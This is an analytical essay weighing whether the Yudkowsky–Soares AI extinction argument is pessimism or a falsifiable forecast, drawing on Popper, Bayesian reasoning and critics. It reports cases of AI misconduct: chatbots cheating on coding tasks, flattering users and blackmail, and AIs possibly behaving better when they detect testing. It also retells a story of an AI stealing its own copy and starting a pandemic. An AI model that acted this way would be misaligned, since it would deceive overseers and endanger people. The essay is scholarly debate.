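# Is the Yudkowsky–Soares AI doom argument pessimism or a testable forecast?

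## What Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and under what conditions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than people, using roughly the methods companies use now, it would kill every human being. Some critics attribute the prediction to pessimism, and some object that no observation could refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the prediction follows from an argument, and that readers should judge that argument.

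Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they have studied the problem for two decades. MIRI also helped create the industry it warns about. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes their account of introducing the founders of what became Google DeepMind to their first major funder at a conference MIRI organised. They also say that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". They now view these effects with "ambivalence or regret".

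### The thesis sentence

On the book's seventh page, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if any company or group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The prediction has a trigger, a condition on methods and an outcome, and a reader can accept or doubt each separately. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) quotes the whole sentence and judges it unproven.

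Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast applies if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than any human, and than humanity collectively, at nearly every mental task, including scientific discovery, invention, planning and strategy. Their second definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, excludes problems that leave little room to improve on human performance, such as playing noughts and crosses. An AI that outdoes every mathematician only at mathematics would still not qualify, nor would a product qualify just because a company calls it superintelligence. Mowshowitz explicitly sets aside what he calls the "hype thing", the superintelligence that Meta hopes will help it sell advertising on its smart glasses.

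AI Frontiers points out that in the fictional story in the middle of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" would already outcompete people, because it could copy itself at will and work faster without breaks. If so, the danger might begin before anyone had built a superintelligence as the book defines it. The book's thesis sentence covers only superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares should be judged on that claim.

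Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their prediction to AI built with "anything remotely like" today's techniques and understanding. That phrase is inexact, so how close the methods must be is a matter of judgement. They do not hold that superintelligence must be deadly regardless of who builds it or how. On the book's website, in *Are you just pessimistic?*, they write that "with a lot more time" humanity could put itself in a position to build it safely.

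Yudkowsky and Soares mean "everyone dies" literally. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the book, stresses this, but he would write that everyone *probably* dies. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is also a little softer than the book, calling human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Unlike the book's "will die," that wording allows for survival, so the book's claim is bolder and more likely to be wrong.

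### Why the "if" matters

The thesis is a conditional forecast. It predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds and leaves open what happens otherwise. AI Frontiers notes that Yudkowsky and Soares put the "if" in their title on purpose. The last part of the book argues for an international agreement to halt the development of AI that could lead to superintelligence, and they think humanity can reach such an agreement.

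It is easy to confuse a forecast of this kind with a p(doom), the probability a person states that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. (Definitions and dates vary from speaker to speaker.) The two are related by simple arithmetic. Leaving aside catastrophes from lesser AI systems,

p(doom) = (chance that someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's) × (chance that everyone dies if they do).

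The book is about the second factor, the probability that superintelligence would be fatal if built. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of being built and a 95% chance of being fatal if it is. Her p(doom) is 19%. Another person thinks it is 90% likely to be built but only 30% likely to be fatal if it is, which gives 27%. The first person nearly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, even though her p(doom) is lower.

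Published figures seldom separate the danger of superintelligence from the chance that someone prevents it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. This estimate is unconditional, so Yudkowsky had to be nearly certain both that superintelligence would be deadly and that nobody would prevent it. Somebody could share the first belief while rejecting the second. MIRI quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI: a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and, from April 2024, a risk of "more than 50%" of "the existential threat". Only the first has a deadline, so the two need not contradict each other, but they can't be compared directly.

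### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize their doom argument in four steps on their website. Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human. They will probably succeed at some point. Current methods give people very little ability to choose where such AIs would steer the world. The AIs could steer it in many directions, most of them bad for people.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's starting point, that companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans. Soares told the Carnegie Endowment's podcast that most of the leading AI companies are rushing to do so, and their executives have announced as much themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky and Soares cite plans to build "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Yudkowsky and Soares advise some skepticism about such talk, but say the executives are plainly not treating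 superintelligence as something to avoid.

The claim that AI companies will succeed in building AI that surpasses humans is already a forecast, though a loose one. Kraus finds three grounds for it in the book: the companies have strong profit motives, they could build AI that automates AI research and speeds up later progress, and no law of physics keeps machines below the human level. MIRI adds the example of the board game Go, in which AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest within about a year. This shows that AI need not stop at the human level. It shows less about how fast AI would pass that level in science or politics, where nobody can play millions of practice games with a clear winner.

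The third step of the argument concerns alignment, the question of whether an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can secure alignment because of how AI systems are made. A language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights. In training, a program works out for each weight whether a tiny increase would have made the correct output more or less probable, adjusts the weight accordingly, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The engineers understand this procedure, but they can't tell from the finished weights what the system will do, much as parents know how to make a baby without knowing how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

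Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to succeed at tasks trains it to pursue goals, in the thin sense in which the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win: it defends its pieces, sets traps and ends up winning. The system acquires whichever goals happened to produce good scores in training, and once circumstances change, these may diverge from what its developers intended. Their main example is evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food. The descendants of those ancestors invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. Kraus replies that AI companies, unlike evolution, have many engineers who can pause the process, test the results and make changes.

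The remaining claim is that most goals an AI could have would end badly for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with an invented prophecy that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Someone could write hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but it would still be a poor bet, because such a specific outcome won't happen unless something powerful steers towards it. They think a future that suits humans is specific in the same way, and that an AI could bring about a different one without hating anyone. AI Frontiers retells their comparison with orangutans, whose forests people clear for the land, without any ill will towards the animals.

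*The Problem* separately lists two points that the short version leaves implicit: a superintelligence would pursue goals, and one with the wrong goals would be lethal. The second point requires that the AI be able to defeat humanity. Kraus counts whether it could among the questions the authors have not settled, since intelligence is not the same as power. Another is what will happen before the first superhuman system exists, which bears on the condition in the thesis. If researchers use weaker AIs to make real progress on alignment, the methods may no longer resemble today's by the time anyone can build superintelligence.

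### Easy calls and hard calls

The thesis sentence gives no date and doesn't say how people would die, which would be serious gaps in most forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares defend these omissions by distinguishing "hard calls", which nobody can make reliably, from "easy calls", which a careful person can.

Their best-known example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water, from a passage that Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes at length. No one can work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but anyone can predict that the ice will have melted, because almost all the ways the molecules might move and collide spread the heat through the glass. One can, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "know where almost all paths lead" without knowing which path the molecules will take. Similarly, because winning lottery numbers are unpredictable, someone with one ticket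 can be almost sure of losing.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain what can be predicted about a superintelligence. A person playing Stockfish cannot foresee its moves, since that would take someone at least as good at chess as the program, but can easily foresee who will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* argues more generally that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward.

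The ice cube comparison illustrates the fourth step of the doom argument: if nearly all the goals an AI might have lead to human extinction, a forecaster need not know which goal it will have. The Stockfish comparison illustrates the claim that people would lose the contest. Neither gives a reason to believe that AI is like ice or chess in the relevant way. Predictions about ice rest on a theory of heat and everyday experience, and predictions about Stockfish rest on a long record of games. There is no such record for superintelligence, so the confidence has to come entirely from the argument that almost all paths lead to the same outcome. Quirk, who is sympathetic to the book, objects that the physics example suggests a certainty close to that of natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anybody would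 have expected to kill her.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026) disputes the chess comparison. He argues that the smarter player can always find a way to win at chess, but that intelligence doesn't remove physical obstacles. An AI would still have to move vast amounts of material across the globe and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI kills all humans in 2030. His objection is strong against a date that close. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who name no year, unless the obstacles would also delay the AI long enough for people to notice and stop it.

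Yudkowsky and Soares refuse on principle to name a year in which smarter-than-human AI will be developed. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they recall the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. MIRI gives a rough range in *The Problem*, where it says its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. This range concerns only when such AI might arrive, and the thesis could still be correct if the range is wrong.

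Yudkowsky and Soares are just as noncommittal about how AI would kill everyone. Their best guess is that it would use "weird technology" that people did not know was possible, as the Aztecs did not know guns were possible until they faced them. They offer the story in the middle of the book as an illustration of one route, in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that replicate themselves. Quirk worries that readers who find flaws in Sable's plan will believe they have refuted the thesis.

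### Where the prediction stands in December 2026

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and no existing system outperforms every human at nearly every mental task, let alone humanity as a whole. But AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using websites, have spread since the book came out. The anniversary review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) describes ordinary programmers handing over software tasks that take hours, and a model from the company Anthropic with the hacking ability of a nation state. Agents also carry out a growing share of AI research, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to bring superintelligence sooner.

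The central prediction is therefore untested. People's survival so far is not evidence against it, because Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics all expected people to survive the present kind of AI. More capable agents don't confirm it either. They make superintelligence look closer, but someone who thinks it would be harmless can expect it just as soon. The direct test would be to build superintelligence, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would be alive to record the result. So it matters what kind of claim this is and what could count for or against it before superintelligence is built.

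## Is the argument a form of pessimism?

People who call Yudkowsky and Soares pessimists may mean that the two are gloomy by temperament, that they have concluded one particular thing will go badly, or that they hold a worldview that leads them to interpret all evidence the same way. Each meaning needs its own test, because a person's temperament doesn't determine whether their conclusion is right or whether evidence could change their worldview.

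### Gloomy people?

Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, makes the charge about temperament most bluntly. He traces the book to Yudkowsky's fear of death, citing the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for his brother, who died in 2004 at 19. Watkins thinks death has always been Yudkowsky's real subject. A writer for the Social Science Research Council similarly finds warnings of an AI apocalypse most interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

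Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they are "realists" by disposition. They say they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, new medicines and many other technologies, and they think they worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They believe in "the goodness of humanity" and think the future will probably be wonderful if people don't wipe themselves out. They make an exception for AI smarter than humans because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build still more powerful technology.

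People can misjudge their own temperament, and Yudkowsky and Soares have an obvious interest in seeming level-headed. But in their reply they name specific technologies they aren't gloomy about. Someone gloomy by nature would probably be gloomy about nuclear reactors and genetic engineering too, as plenty of people are.

Yudkowsky's history also fits badly with Watkins's explanation. Sigal Samuel, who interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares for Vox, reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025) that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence. He told her he still considers superintelligence desirable, because it could help humanity settle around another star before the sun dies. Watkins himself recounts that the young Yudkowsky was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence, later thought it dangerous but possible to align, and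 only then became the leading "doomer". If Yudkowsky feared death throughout, the fear can't explain why he changed his mind. It would also have given him a reason to keep hoping for a machine that might abolish death.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with how Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves is a post Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022. In it, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He meant the title as a joke but the outlook seriously. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable".

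In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critic of the post takes it to argue that humanity is very likely doomed, so people should try to maximise the log odds of its survival, and that thinking in terms of dignity will help them do so. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from one in three to one in two, so both count as about the same amount of progress in log odds. Someone who thinks survival very unlikely can therefore still see a point in working for it. The critic accepted the goal for the sake of argument but found the slogan "demotivating and depressing".

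The post is much bleaker than the website, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity has the ability to "hit the brakes" on AI, and a reader who knew only the post could reasonably take its author for a fatalist. But the post is poor evidence that a gloomy disposition produced the belief in doom, because we would expect anyone who believed the argument and saw nobody acting on it to despair about AI.

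### Expecting one thing to go badly

The thesis is pessimistic in that it predicts a terrible outcome. Soares told Samuel that his probability of catastrophe was "above 95 percent". He objected even to the word "risk", saying that people in a car careening towards a cliff would shout for somebody to stop the car rather than talk about "gravity risk".

Calling the argument pessimistic describes its forecast but doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will collapse under a certain load is pessimistic about the bridge, and the sensible response is to check the calculation. High and low estimates of the probability of doom are both claims about the world, and both need reasons.

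Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has heard hopeful stories from AI optimists and scary ones from the two of them, knows that the future is hard to predict, and settles on a "medium-sized probability of AI catastrophe". This middle position may seem reasonable, and someone who holds it might ask why the scary stories should get more weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of pessimism by comparing hopeful stories about superintelligence to a prophecy about eight purple whales. Writers could fill one book with stories in which the prophecy comes true and another with stories in which it doesn't, but nobody would conclude that its chance is about a half, because "the dominant forces steering the world" would have to be aiming for it. They say they are in the position of someone who has to answer the purple-whale stories one at a time. They argue that each hopeful story, such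 as one in which a superintelligence finds humans fascinating, requires the future to follow a single narrow path when many others are open.

They are right that you can't estimate a probability by counting stories, because anyone can turn one story into ten by changing the details. This undermines the lazy case for fifty-fifty odds, and it would equally undermine a case for doom that rested on the number of ways things could go wrong.

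The comparison also assumes that a good outcome is as narrow a target as the whale prophecy, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for that. The prophecy specifies an exact number of whales and a colour that no whale has, whereas countless different futures would count as people surviving and living well. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that those futures are still a small fraction of what a superintelligence might do, since humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". But a narrow target is hard to hit only if nobody is aiming at it with any skill, as their own remark about dominant forces allows. AI companies are trying to build systems that suit people. The whale comparison can't show whether training can achieve this or instead produces goals from a wide range that developers barely control, because that depends on how machine learning works.

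*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) disputes a closely related step. Yudkowsky and Soares write that many possible goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and that most of them would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and his co-authors reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody refuses the cookies on those grounds.

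It is a good reply, because a list of possible goals doesn't show how likely each one is. But the coworker seems safe largely because people have long experience with coworkers, and hardly any of them poison the office. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. The cookie example shows that counting possible goals can't establish doom by itself, but it doesn't show that good goals are likely.

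Yudkowsky and Soares add that someone who stays at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. That seems right as a point about policy, but accepting it doesn't require agreeing that everyone "will die".

### What a motive can show

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whatever the motives of the person making it. A man who is terrified of fire may still be right that the house is burning. Watkins concedes at the end of his essay, "I can’t tell you if AI will one day kill us all". Even if his account of Yudkowsky's psychology were entirely true, it would not affect whether the doom argument is sound.

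The same issue came up in September 2026 between the psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI doom, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied calling Alexander names. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, but agreed that nobody should confuse attacking an idea with attacking a person.

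Motives do matter when readers have to take someone's judgement on trust. No calculation in the book yields Soares's 95%. The figure depends on how narrow he thinks the range of safe AI goals is, how well he thinks developers could learn to give an AI such goals, and how much weight he gives to analogies with evolution. Another person could accept every fact he cites and arrive at 30%. If fear, pride or money seems to have biased an estimate like this, readers should rely on it less and look for people without the same bias. But discounting Soares's 95% is no reason to replace it with 5%.

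Optimists deserve the same scrutiny. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) accuses Pinker of doubting, at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models, that AI would get much more intelligent. By Alexander's account, Pinker did so in 2019, guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple problems such as adding one trophy to two, and doubted again in 2023 that progress would be rapid. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander selected these remarks as Pinker's opponent, and they concern how capable AI would become, not whether very capable AI would kill anyone. They are still a reason to trust Pinker less when he judges what AI will be unable to do.

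Money can bias people for or against the doom argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open their essay by noting that critics say their work "will destroy the world". They would have to give up a good deal if they came to agree with those critics. But they formed their views on AI safety before they started the company, so those views may have led them to start it, rather than the reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and an institute whose main work is now to warn people.

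Some critics suspect that the doom story serves commercial interests. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* repeats the slogan "The paranoia is the marketing", meaning that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. That may be a fair account of some executives, but it is an odd one of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop those executives from building the product. Their warnings could still help to sell it.

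### A worldview that absorbs everything

Calling the argument pessimism is a serious objection only if it means that Yudkowsky and Soares would hold their view whatever happened. Their confidence would then be no evidence about AI.

Samuel gives a sympathetic version of it. Reading the book and then its critics reminded her of the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never as both at once. She found each side's case compelling when she adopted its point of view, but had trouble weighing the two against each other. She has a background in philosophy and can usually do this, so she took the difficulty as a clue that she was dealing with two worldviews. She describes a worldview as a combination of basic assumptions, evidence, methods of interpreting evidence, ways of making predictions, and values. Because these parts interlock, a faulty assumption can go unnoticed among sound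 ones, and the whole will look more plausible than it is.

Her diagnosis applies to both camps, and the rival camp accepts it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that their aim is "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". But Samuel's title goes further than her evidence. Both sides can have arguments even if a reader struggles to hold the two views in mind at once, and she calls many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling". She recommends taking each story apart and examining the pieces, which is also how one examines an argument.

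Barnett and his co-authors write that the book's method is closer to theology than to science. They say Yudkowsky and Soares build elaborate theories about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, support them with long chains of abstract reasoning, explain their concepts through parables, and offer a stark choice between alignment and extinction, with no room for muddling through. They distinguish this from simply being wrong. Belief in a flat Earth is wrong, but they wouldn't call it theological, because it starts from observations, however badly interpreted.

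Some of these criticisms are less damning than they sound. Anyone who forecasts the effects of a future technology has to reason about something that doesn't exist yet, and readers can set the parables aside and still assess the argument. The stark choice follows from the claim, which Barnett and his co-authors dispute, that developers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Their strongest accusation is that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to each piece of awkward evidence by saying that their theory was compatible with it all along.

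The argument can look like pessimism because of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat chatbots' behaviour. They write that when an AI insists it is friendly, this is "just not very much evidence" about what is inside it, because its developers trained it until it said that sort of thing. Yet they count six kinds of bad behaviour, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users to excess, as evidence for their theory. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien.

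It can be reasonable to weigh bad behaviour more heavily than good. If training pushes hard towards friendliness, friendly words are likely whatever the system's goals are, so misconduct that persists despite training is more informative. But someone who becomes more worried when they see misconduct must become at least slightly less worried when they look for it and find none, or they aren't using the evidence.

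Yudkowsky and Soares have both changed their views on AI. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with John Horgan, Yudkowsky advised people who have made a mistake to say "Oops" and admit that they were not even a little right. He did abandon his early enthusiasm for building superintelligence. In 2014, Soares put the chance of making advanced AI safe at about 5%. He later raised his estimate to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and lowered it again when the political situation got worse.

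MIRI's public tone has shifted too. Less than two years after Yudkowsky called survival unattainable, the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) found "a glimmer of hope" in how policymakers had begun to discuss extinction after the release of ChatGPT. One of the key points in MIRI's *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

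Yudkowsky and Soares do revise their views, but these more hopeful revisions were mostly about whether people would cooperate, take the danger seriously and stop in time. Those revisions affect the chance that somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods. The book's thesis concerns the chance that everyone dies if somebody does. On that question, the one large change on record was towards doom, when Yudkowsky lost faith in his original project. The evidence may have supported that change, but a critic can fairly ask what would make the two men more hopeful again.

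Valentine (2025), a member of LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people should "seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine suspects that talk about the threat resembles a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. The proposal usefully sets a deadline, but AI agents have advanced so much since June 2025 that its condition may never be met. Even if it were, slow progress would mainly show that superintelligence was further away than people had thought, and the book's thesis doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. To answer the worldview charge, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to name something people could observe before superintelligence exists that would make the two of them think it less likely to kill everyone.

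## What would make the argument a testable forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is unusually hard to score, because it can't be tested unless someone builds superintelligence, and nobody would be left to record the result if it came true. People could record a result only if they survived a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods, which would prove the prediction wrong.

The thesis therefore does rule something out, but even if that happened, a determined defender could avoid conceding for a while. The thesis sets no deadline, so ten years after the first superintelligence the defender could insist that the killing had yet to start. The defender could also argue that a harmless superintelligence had not been built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares could fix both problems by specifying how long people would have to survive for the thesis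 to be wrong and which methods would count. Even then, anyone who wants to judge the claim before superintelligence is built needs intermediate predictions, meaning things that people should see before the final outcome if the theory is right.

### Falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory in his lecture *Science* (1957). He traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once told him about a child whose case didn't seem to fit this theory. Adler explained it easily without having seen the child, and said he was certain because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted his earlier cases in the same way and counted each one as further support for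 the theory.

Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child. In each case, the explanation was that the man felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to do something. Adler's admirers saw this as a strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness because no one could have used the theory to predict which act to expect.

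Einstein had taken a risk that Adler had not. His theory implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should seem to shift slightly away from it. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars around the sun during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one of the same stars at night. Finding no shift would have refuted Einstein's theory, and before Einstein hardly anyone would have expected the shift he predicted.

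Popper meant his falsifiability test to separate science from pseudo-science, not truth from falsehood, and he allowed that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth". Showing that the doom argument is unfalsifiable would therefore show that Yudkowsky and Soares can't have got their confidence from observation, but it wouldn't show that superintelligence is safe. Popper also thought that testability comes in degrees, which suits this case better than a yes or no.

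### Testing a theory along with its assumptions

Scientists seldom get a refutation as clean as the one Einstein risked. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that they can never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other assumptions to predict what they should see. If the prediction fails, any of those assumptions may be wrong rather than the hypothesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the classic example of Uranus, which didn't move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have given up the theory, but instead they gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also didn't fit Newton's theory, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between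 Mercury and the sun. That explanation failed, and nobody explained Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

The doom argument rests on a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals. To derive a prediction about today's chatbots from this theory, we have to assume that they are enough like a superintelligence, that they are capable enough to have stable goals, and that they don't behave better when they notice they are being tested. If the prediction fails, a defender can blame any of these assumptions instead of the theory.

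Barnett and his co-authors wrote in an essay that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although this is what the theory "would most naturally predict". S.K., who annotated the essay on LessWrong, answers that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying mankind, and that leading models can probably detect when researchers are testing them.

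These answers could turn out like Neptune, which astronomers found, or like Vulcan, which they never did. Adams and Leverrier defended Newton's theory by predicting where to look for a new planet, and S.K.'s answers can also be checked. If AIs behave well only because they are weak or because they recognise tests, they should behave worse as they grow stronger and when they think nobody is watching. A defender who sees neither happen and invents another excuse is like the astronomers who kept searching for Vulcan.

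### Predicting beforehand and explaining afterwards

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a theory deserves extra credit for a result its author predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts the dispute. William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the prediction, makes the hypothesis stronger.

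A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher explains much of the disagreement. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred results before the first flip, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same 99 results and the same prediction, yet nearly everyone would trust the second person more. Maher argues that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas anybody can recite results they have seen.

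Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour by chatbots, but they compiled the list after the behaviour had appeared, so it looks more like a record than a prediction. They were arguing that alignment would be difficult long before chatbots existed, so they didn't construct the theory to fit chatbots, and this gives the theory some support. The support would be stronger if they had said in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to expect and how often. "AIs will do things their developers didn't intend" is a much broader claim, which covers both blackmail and the frequent use of odd punctuation.

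### How much one observation should count

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the observation if one theory is true, divided by its probability if a rival theory is true.

Suppose a woman gives the doom theory a 10% chance of being right and gives the other 90% to a rival theory on which developers can keep AI under control. She then learns that an AI agent has cheated on a task. She thinks this was 90% likely if the doom theory is right and 60% likely if the rival is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Her new probability for the doom theory is

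(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14%.

The doom theory made the observation very likely, the observation came, and she has moved by only four percentage points. Now suppose the rival had made cheating only 10% likely. The ratio is then 9, and her new probability is

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 50%.

The doom theory did equally well in both cases. The difference comes only from how much the result should have surprised someone who believed the rival theory. This puts Popper's point about risk into numbers. It also fits one of the definitions of a novel prediction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which counts a result as novel if the best rival theory doesn't imply it. Astronomers already knew about Mercury's orbit when Einstein explained it, but it still supported his theory because Newton's had not accounted for it.

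The same arithmetic applies when a prediction fails. If the woman in the first example had looked for cheating and found none, her 10% would have fallen to just under 3%. When a theory makes something 90% likely, not finding it lowers the theory's probability more than finding it would raise it, at least if the rival theory also made it fairly likely.

Six independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together have a ratio of about 11 and would raise a probability of 10% to 56%. But the six kinds of misconduct on Yudkowsky and Soares's list may not be independent, because they all come from language models that companies trained in similar ways on similar text. If a single cause explains them all, such as imitation of the bad behaviour in that text, the probability should stay much closer to 14%, the result of one such observation.

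### The charge that nothing early could count

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligence, "with no testable predictions about earlier systems", is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they ask for a theory with some evidence behind it.

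*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question posted on LessWrong, raises a related complaint about the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The poster finds that they list alternative routes to extinction, so that whenever someone closes off one route, "a new one will pop up". Listing several routes is reasonable because extinction is more likely if there are more ways it could happen. But each closed route should then lower the estimated probability a little, and a forecaster whose estimate never moves isn't taking the closed routes into account.

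The charge is too strong as Barnett and his co-authors state it, because Yudkowsky and Soares propose a test on existing systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose strange drives merely happen to coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. To tell them apart, they write, "we need to look at the edge cases", meaning strange and high-pressure situations. Their prediction would fail if chatbots remained decent however odd or stressful the situation, and that would be strong evidence against their "alien drives" theory.

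Yudkowsky and Soares say AIs' behaviour in edge cases favours alien drives over the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Misconduct in edge cases is strong evidence against that theory, but it is only weak evidence for alien drives over the "human drives" that Barnett and his co-authors see in it.

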